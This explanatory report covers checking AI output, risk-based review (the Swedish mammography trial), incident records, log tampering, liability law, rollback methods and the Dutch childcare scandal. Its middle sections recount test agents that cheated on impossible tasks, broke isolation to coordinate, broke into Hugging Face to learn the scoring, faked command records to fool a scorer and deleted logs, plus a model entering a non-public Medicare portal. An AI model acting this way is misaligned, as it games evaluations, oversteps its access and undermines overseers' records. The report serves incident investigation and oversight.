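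Companies still have reasons to deploy AI in this zone. They receive the savings immediately and bear only part of any later loss, as in the example of the $200 share. In the model, a company's spending on verification falls to the minimum as its liability approaches zero. Careful companies also create benefits they can't charge for, such as tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that competitors can use. If buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work, they won't pay extra for verification, so cheaper unverified work takes over the market.

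Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails, which would make checking worth more to the company that pays for it. Based on their model, they predict that experts will be hired mainly in fields where failure is expensive for the company deploying the AI, such as health care, finance and defence.

The model also offers an alternative to more checking, which is to deploy less. It estimates the harmful output as

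(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

where alignment is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the system does what people intend. With 1,000 units of work, alignment of 0.9 and 60% of the work verified, 40 units are harmful. To get down to 20, a company could halve the work or verify 80% of it. Nobody can measure alignment precisely enough to use this as a real limit, but the advice is sensible. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, puts it as expanding automation only as fast as the company can trust it.

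#### Does checking have to take human time?

The model's gloomier predictions depend on verification remaining limited by human time. Some of the evidence described earlier fits that assumption. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviews with a written comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, while the amount of code waiting for review grew much faster.

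Mathematics is the clearest exception. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement. Catalini and colleagues call such cases easy verification. But they also reclassify a check as ordinary "execution" once a machine can perform it, as with an automated software test, so their claim that verification needs humans is partly true by definition. They also take as given how much work will continue to need human checking, which is the practical question.

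The model also assumes that using AI to check AI makes matters much worse, because both make the same mistakes. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that an AI check can help despite this overlap. The testers and the automated check missed some of the same commands, but adding the check would still have cut the number that got past the testers from 910 to 110. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not hold for subtler errors.

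A check can take little work even when the feedback delay is long. A mistranslated will may cause no trouble for 20 years, but a translator can find the mistake this afternoon by comparing the translation with the original. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever approves the work is responsible for it during the whole delay, and charges for that risk. This is true of insurance, but an insurer's premium is separate from a translator's hours, and the supply of experts limits only the hours.

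The assumption therefore seems sound for work like corporate strategy, where no better evidence exists until the outcome is known. It is too pessimistic when someone can compare the output with a reliable source, and wrong when a computer can do the whole check.

### Getting more from the same hours

Catalini and colleagues expect that reviewers will have to sample and prioritise as the amount of AI work grows. Deming's all-or-nothing rule doesn't forbid this, because it applies to items that are all alike. AI outputs differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, so a company can check some kinds fully and others hardly at all.

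#### Sampling to measure

Reviewing a random sample catches few of the errors, but it lets a company estimate how common they are. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 outputs a month, reviewing 1,000 would take about 83 hours, instead of 8,300 for all of them. If 2% of outputs were wrong and reviewers caught 90% of the errors they saw, they would find about 18, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1% and 3%. They could repeat the review after each update. Without a sample, the company can't apply the break-even rule or notice when a once-reliable kind of output gets worse.

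#### Routing by risk

To decide which outputs to review fully, a company can rank them by the loss that each dollar of checking prevents. The table uses invented numbers and a detection rate of 70%.

| Output | Error rate | Loss per error | Cost of a check | Loss prevented per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine letter | 4% | $50 | $5 | $0.28 |
| Refund | 1% | $400 | $2 | $1.40 |
| Contract clause | 0.5% | $20,000 | $40 | $1.75 |

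The company should check all the contract clauses and refunds, and only sample the letters, even though letters have by far the most errors.

The best evidence that routing works comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. About 90% of the mammograms in this group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field.

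*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after screening. The false alarms below are women recalled for more tests who did not have cancer.

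| | Double reading | AI-supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They needed 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 under double reading. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do.

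This is strong evidence that the hospitals could cut the work without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that they missed fewer. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be slow cancers that double reading would have caught at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images. The routing reduced the number of readings, but the marks may account for much of the extra detection.

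The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). But results elsewhere are similar. After Denmark's national programme introduced AI-assisted reading, workload fell by about a third, detection rose and false alarms fell. In another prospective trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found.

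British experience suggests that hospitals need to do more than connect the software to their existing IT systems, though in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, describes adoption as little more than that. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibrating. A hospital that had trusted the original thresholds could have sent the wrong cases to a single reader.

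Companies that want to copy this approach for AI-written letters or code face two further difficulties. The Swedish software sorted X-rays, but a company's AI system might sort its own work and rate an output as low-risk because of the same blind spot that caused the error. The Swedish researchers also had two years of follow-up in which missed cancers could come to light. Most companies have nothing comparable, so they should keep checking random samples from the low-risk group. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, including those rated low-risk.

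#### Stricter checks for irreversible acts

Ranking by average loss works badly for rare disasters, because nobody knows their probabilities. For actions that nobody can undo, a company can instead require a person to approve each one beforehand, however reliable the system has been. Reviewing a sample afterwards is enough for drafts that employees can correct, but it can't restore a deleted database that had no backup.

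This is practical only if the list of such actions is short. If an agent asks permission for everything, its users will get into the habit of approving, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests. For these actions, the company could require two people to approve separately, or add a waiting period in which either can cancel. It also needs limits on running totals, so that an agent can't avoid the check by splitting one large payment into 50 small ones.

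The company must also decide what happens when no reviewer is available. Catalini and colleagues recommend that a system fall back on a cautious default when people can't verify what it is doing. An agent that gets no answer about deleting the database would then leave it alone, and the lack of a reviewer would cause only a delay.

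## Keeping the records needed to reconstruct a failure

When verification misses a failure, somebody has to reconstruct it from records, establishing what the system did, how it was configured, and who was affected. The organisation has to set up this record-keeping in advance, because nobody can recover an instruction or an approval that the software never saved.

### What an investigator has to find out

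Suppose an insurer's AI agent reads customers' letters and updates their policies. One morning it cancels 40 policies that the customers wanted to renew. An investigator would need answers to these questions:

| Question | Record that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| What exactly was running? | The full configuration, from model version to settings, with the time of every change |
| What information did the agent have? | The letters, retrieved documents and stored memory, as they stood at the time |
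| What did it do? | Every tool call, with the result that came back |
| What did it send out? | The messages as customers received them |
| What was it allowed to do? | Its permissions at the time, and the rule that authorised each action |
| Did anyone approve it? | The approver's name, the time, and what the screen showed them |
| Who was affected? | A customer or account number attached to each action |
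| In what order did things happen? | Timestamps from one clock, and a record of which agent passed work to which |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of such incidents into flaws in the system, factors in its surroundings, and errors of understanding. Any of these could explain the 40 cancellations. The model may have changed overnight, a letter may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have misread a clear request. The cancellation notices would look the same in each case, so the investigator needs the configuration and the inputs to tell which cause was responsible.

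Kasneci and Kasneci want the record of every action to include the rule that authorised it, the evidence the agent used and any signs of uncertainty at the time. The rule is easy to leave out, but without it the insurer can't tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions or had been given too many. An agent with a memory also needs a record of what it stored and when. If it wrongly noted in March that a customer wanted to leave and acted on the note in June, the record of the June action alone would look reasonable.

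The insurer probably won't hold all of these records itself. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single company in the supply chain sees the whole system. The developer doesn't know how customers use its model, and the insurer may never hear about weaknesses the developer knows of, often because the developer treats them as confidential. A contract can settle in advance which records each company keeps and how quickly it must hand them over. A shared reference number on every request would make it possible to match the two companies' records.

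Aviation solved a similar problem with the flight data recorder, which runs on every flight and sits in a casing built to survive a crash. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record their sensor data and internal state. An AI agent's recorder would need to keep its records for much longer than an airliner's, which holds roughly the last 25 hours. That is enough for a plane because people know at once that it has crashed, but they may not notice an agent's mistake for months.

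### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

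#### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and revealed the order of events and which credentials the intruder had touched.

The company first tried commercial AI models for the investigation, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. From its logs, the company could determine what the intruder had done, but not who was behind it or which model was involved.

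OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

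OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. An alert on 27 June led staff to the same kind of activity, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and preserved its storage. However, nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put these records together. The managers responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these warnings could have led it to act sooner.

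#### How outsiders analysed 1,200 agents

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they had to work with:

| Record | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
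| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main message board, containing about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | A small share that the agents sent by other routes |
| Actions and written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Short stretches of most transcripts |
| Time order | Approximate start and end times for each transcript | The time of each action |
| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran about 5% of the agents | The internal research model that ran the rest |
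| OpenAI's knowledge | Conversations with nine researchers, and data on request | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

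To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six, leaving one unexplained. They conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the activity. By the formula used earlier for test results, one miss in 100 is compatible with a gap of up to about 4.7%, so "over 95%" would be safer. Either way, the test is convincing and takes little effort, and any investigator could copy it because it doesn't depend on trusting whoever supplied the records.

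Recovering the missing times took more work. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours, and the test could not measure errors well where clock readings were sparse. As a result, the investigators are unsure of the order of some discoveries that the agents made within hours of each other. If OpenAI's software had saved a timestamp with every action, the investigators would not have needed to estimate the times.

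Agents had also faked the record of what a command did in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Their reasoning shows that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts for signs of cheating. All the fakes found were small and obvious tests. Subtle ones would have been harder to find, so the investigators can't rule out that they missed some.

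Three people could not have read this material in the time available. The investigators gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 12 passes through the whole set, each looking for one kind of behaviour. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of it by hand but had to trust much of the rest.

The AI analysis is the weakest part of the investigation. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. An early search for deception found none of the faked commands. The analysts also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but doubt they would have noticed if they had.

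#### What they established and how long it took

The main findings seem solid. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Messages, transcripts and the agents' written reasoning all support this account, and Hugging Face's logs independently confirm the break-in.

Less is known about how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse and whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, and it removed some details of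 how the research model was trained. The investigators state that they disclosed any other important removals.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They published on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms and six weeks after the attack ended. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Why running the system again may not reproduce the failure

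Engineers usually investigate a software fault by repeating the steps that led to it. With an AI system, the same steps may not reproduce the fault.

One reason a failure can be hard to reproduce is that a language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can produce different answers. If a request fails one time in 200, an investigator who repeats it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failure.

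Saving the random numbers would help, but the output can also depend on things outside the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks. One appeared only when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together, and it also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on the Sonnet 4 model, but removed the suspect code there as a precaution.

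Another fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The model and the user's request were the same on either server, so a record of the configuration would have to include which server handled the request.

The model itself may no longer be available. Developers retire old versions, and a deployer that relies on a developer's service can't keep its own copy. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of shutting down the research model on 25 July and locking away its files. The outside investigators arrived five days later and could not run the model, and according to OpenAI, neither could its own researchers. A company could secure a model and still let investigators run it by keeping one copy in a sealed environment, but this carries its own risk when the model has just broken out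 of a test environment.

Outside data also changes, so a web page that an agent read in June may be different in September. OpenAI's simulations of past conversations had the same problem with web searches. Investigators can avoid this problem by saving what each tool returned and feeding it back during the replay, but this works only until the replayed agent makes a tool call that the original didn't. If the original agent opened a customer's file and the replayed one searches for the customer's address, there is no saved result for that search.

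Replay is therefore better for estimating how often a system fails than for establishing what it did on a particular day. If the insurer ran each of its 40 letters through the agent 50 times and the agent cancelled the policy almost every time, the cause would probably be in the letters or the instructions. If the agent cancelled no policies, the insurer would have only the records from that morning as evidence of what happened.

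### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Reed and colleagues warn that if an investigator asks the agent why it cancelled the policies, its fluent answer need not be true. The model has no memory of the calculations behind its earlier action, so it writes a plausible explanation from the transcript, which the investigator could also read.

In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku discussed earlier, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

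Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it dates from the event and can influence what the model does next. In the Hugging Face case, the agents wrote openly about cheating and apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, even while they were faking their commands. Without that reasoning, the investigators could hardly have learned that the agents were after the scoring method.

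Written reasoning can still leave things out. The investigators found very few passages in which agents considered how to avoid detection by humans. This is some evidence that the agents rarely tried to, but the investigators could only count what the agents wrote down. Treating the reasoning as a lead and checking it against actions is safer. For example, if the insurance agent wrote that a customer had asked to cancel, the investigator can read the customer's letter.

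### Protecting the records from tampering

Agents in the OpenAI tests often edited or deleted log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. However, the agents did succeed in faking commands, which put false information into the transcript as it was being recorded.

To stop anyone from changing old entries, a company can send its logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but allows no edits, and give the agent no access to it. To make any changes detectable, it can also chain the entries together by giving each one a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody changes an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly give the latest code to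 an outsider, such as an auditor.

This kind of chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so investigators need a second record, from a system the agent doesn't control, to catch the false ones. The insurer could compare the agent's log with the policy database's list of changes. If the log shows a harmless search at 9:14 and the database shows a cancellation at the same second, the log or its clock is wrong.

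People can also destroy evidence, often while trying to help. An engineer who restarts a misbehaving server may wipe its memory. In the OpenAI tests, resets of the agents' working environments probably erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Staff therefore need to be told to copy the evidence before they clean up, as OpenAI did on 5 July.

### Storage, retention and privacy

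Storing the transcripts would cost very little compared with the $400,000 analysis mentioned earlier, because text takes up little space. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 10 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, together they would take up 52 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $1 a month.

Larger services can also afford to keep text. One with ten million uses a day and 10 kilobytes of text per use would produce 100 gigabytes a day, and storing six months of logs would cost about $360 a month. Keeping screenshots, video and copies of every retrieved document would multiply that cost, and securing the logs would add to it. Finding the right records can be slow. When the outside investigators first asked for the complete data on the attack, OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial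 extra time.

The main reason to delete logs is that they hold a lot of other people's private information, which anyone who steals the logs would get. Users tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, and an agent's log may contain passwords.

Anthropic's 2025 faults show how protecting this information can hinder an investigation. Users began complaining in early August, but the company opened its investigation only in late August and finished removing the faults from its own service in mid-September. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about.

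Anthropic blames privacy limits in part, but it blames its own tests more, because they were too noisy to detect the decline. Three overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different machines. This case is therefore a poor argument for letting engineers read everything. The company promised better tests and tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, which gives engineers permission to look at them.

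A company can reduce the conflict by keeping technical details separate from the content of conversations. The time, model version, server and tools used reveal much less about a person than the conversation does, so the company can keep them longer and let more staff see them. In Anthropic's case, such a record might have exposed the misdirected requests without anyone reading them. The company can encrypt the conversations, delete them sooner and require a stated reason and a second person's approval to open one. When the company learns of an incident, it should stop deleting anything related to it.

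How long a company should keep its logs depends on how long failures take to surface. Many surface slowly, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will often have nothing left to examine.

### The Medicare breach and late notification

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching the cost of Australian health care entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government says those parts were not public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. According to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the access on 24 September and complained about how long disclosure had taken. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)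 cites emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

The two sides still gave different accounts. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account does not mention. Forensic investigators were still examining the claim when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the accounts in September. The agent's transcript and the server's own logs should settle the question if both still exist. Late notice makes the logs less likely to survive, because the server's owner doesn't know to preserve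 them. It also weakens any statement that there is "no evidence" of access to personal records, since the logs that would have contained the evidence may have expired.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for keeping logs and reporting incidents. California and New York have laws on reporting by developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
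| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Same dates in practice |
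| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect.

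Article 12 requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly lets the provider decide what they contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. A provider of any other high-risk system could probably meet the requirement with logs that leave out much of what the insurer's investigator would need. Technical standards may specify some of the missing detail.

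Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to reconstruct the Medicare breach, but not the failure of a biased hiring tool whose effects emerge after two years. Data protection law can also shorten the period. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the company's control, so an employer that uses a vendor's hiring service may have few. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so investigators may still be able to learn how a system was designed after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

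The 15-day reporting periods under Article 73 and SB 53 start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never examines its logs may never have to report anything. Article 73 also requires a report only once the provider has found a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, although the provider may send an incomplete report first. Good records therefore make a company more likely to have to report, which gives a careless company another reason not to keep them.

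The laws may also miss incidents like the two at OpenAI. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but the Medicare breach probably would not. In Europe, the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

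Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Disconnecting the insurer's agent would stop further cancellations and leave its configuration intact, but rewriting its instructions could destroy the best evidence of why it cancelled the policies, unless somebody had saved the old version.

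## Repairing the harm and correcting the cause

Once the insurer knows why its agent cancelled 40 policies, it has to reverse the cancellations, compensate the customers for what they lost, and fix the agent. These are separate jobs, because a customer who bought more expensive cover elsewhere is still out of pocket after the insurer reinstates the old policy, and refunding the difference doesn't stop the agent from cancelling another policy.

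### Reversing what the system did

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context and beliefs from its effects on the outside world. Operators can always roll back the context and beliefs by deleting the later part of the text the agent is working from, but they can roll back the outside effects only in part. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes an undo function for an agent's long-term memory. It saves a complete copy of the memory at every change, and a user can ask in plain language to return to an earlier copy. It is not designed to undo what the agent has done in other companies' systems.

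The agent's state also has to match the outside world. If the insurer reinstates the policies but the agent's notes still list them as cancelled, the agent may turn away a customer with a valid claim. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns about this kind of stale information. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the context and the environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it retries.

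Snapshots work for databases and files too, but restoring one also erases everything that happened after it. If the insurer restored this morning's database, it would recover the 40 policies but lose every claim that customers filed at lunchtime. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this problem in 300 tasks. In each, the researchers made one change to the software around an agent, then a second, legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times, as expected, because it also erases the second change. Saving only the parts that the first change affected worked best where the researchers knew the exact earlier state and could restore it directly. The insurer could do this by saving the status of each policy before the agent touches it. If an employee has since edited the same policy, somebody still has to decide which change to keep.

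Staged commits avoid much of this trouble. The agent writes its changes to a draft, and a separate program applies ("commits") them to the live database only after a check. Programmers work this way when they submit a pull request. Until the commit, a mistake can be undone by deleting the draft.

Engineers use compensating transactions for steps that have already taken effect in somebody else's system. A compensating transaction cancels out an earlier step instead of erasing it. The method, called the saga pattern, splits a long job into steps and pairs each one with a counter-step. It comes from a 1987 database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. If a traveller calls off a trip after an agent has reserved a flight, reserved a hotel and charged a card, the agent works in reverse order, refunding the card, then cancelling the hotel, then cancelling the flight.

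*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to AI agents. SagaLLM works out the counter-steps when it plans the job. STRATUS divides the work into limited transactions, and an "undo agent" records each executed action so that it can revert it. *POLAR* criticises both because people can audit the rollback only after it has run. This is a weakness because an AI-written counter-step can also be wrong. If it sends a refund to the wrong account, for example, the company has two mistakes to fix.

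*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that counter-steps may have to be coordinated when several agents work on the same records. It advises companies to classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and to require explicit authorisation for the last group. It also acknowledges that the gap between its design and what current systems can do is widest for rollback.

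A delay can make a non-compensable act reversible for a while. If payments leave the account 24 hours after the agent orders them, staff can cancel a wrong one without having to recover the money. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a loss of control when people can't reverse AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper models a typical AI developer from public documents, and one of its concerns is a 30-minute lag in monitoring agents that can act much faster. With that lag, a ten-minute hold would end before staff could notice a mistake.

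Few researchers have worked on any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer dealt with outside effects such as a payment or a deletion. The lack of research may matter less in practice than it seems, because banks and booking sites already offer refunds and cancellations that an agent could use.

Some acts can't be undone. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the hospital can ask the stranger to delete the email, but can't make them forget the diagnosis. A company can recover a payment only if it can find the recipient and the recipient still has the money. Doctors can treat a patient after an overdose, but the injury may be permanent.

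### Finding and compensating the people affected

A company has to know whom it harmed before it can compensate them. Complaints are a poor guide, because many people assume the decision was right or never learn that an AI system was involved. The insurer may know about 40 cancellations only because 40 customers called. If its logs link each action to a customer, it can search for every cancellation the agent made in the same configuration.

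The insurer then has to tell these people what happened, what it has already put right and what they can claim. Anyone who disagrees needs a real appeal, and the insurer should stop collecting any disputed money until the appeal ends.

It is hard to appeal a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, in most of the high-risk uses the Act names, including hiring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

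This right covers little until the Act's high-risk rules take effect. It doesn't oblige the deployer to change the decision or pay for the damage, and the deployer may know too little about the developer's model to explain much.

The same division of knowledge makes it hard to decide who should pay. Reed and colleagues suggest allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. This seems fair between companies, but having to prove each company's share would burden victims. They would be better off claiming the full amount from one company, which could then recover the others' shares.

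A new EU directive on product liability will help with some claims. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and covers death, injury and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on their own, although these are the most likely results of a bad decision about a job or a benefit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

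The Dutch government has been compensating parents since 2020 for the way its tax office pursued them over childcare benefits. An algorithm helped officials choose whom to investigate.

#### What the model did and what officials did

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax office adopted in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and learned from experience. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores. When the model selected parents, officials suspended their benefits and investigated them, but could not see what had produced a particular score.

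Officials asked these parents for more evidence, then often refused to say what was missing. They could label a parent a fraudster over an unsigned contract or a late contribution to childcare fees, and demand immediate repayment of large sums. The tax office also had to seize enough money to cover its fraud detection costs, which gave it a reason to collect whether or not an accusation was true. Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021.

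The algorithm was one of several causes. Amnesty also lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, ruthless debt collection and officials' failure to act on warnings, and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination by the model. Investigators pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency, without needing a score for each parent. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

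If officials had asked for the missing signature, a wrongly flagged parent would only have had to do some paperwork. Applying the same rules to parents chosen at random would still have ruined families, but a smaller share of them would probably have been foreign. The model therefore mainly affected which families suffered. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints and found racial discrimination in 28, nearly all of it indirect. People who suspect discrimination are more likely to complain, so these rulings don't show how common it was among all the parents.

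#### What redress has cost

These figures come from the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), and its answers to a parliamentary committee in March, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026). The counts are for the end of 2025.

| | Official figure |
| --- | --- |
| Parents who applied for compensation | 69,577 |
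| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Children known to the scheme | 122,715, of whom 115,368 had received a payment |
| Average award to a recognised parent, before any claim for further damage | about €40,400 |
| Spending to the end of 2025 | about €6.9 billion |
| Expected total | €11.6 billion |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Court-ordered deadlines that the compensation agency missed | 14,083 of 17,937 |

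By October 2026, about 44,000 parents had been recognised and the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

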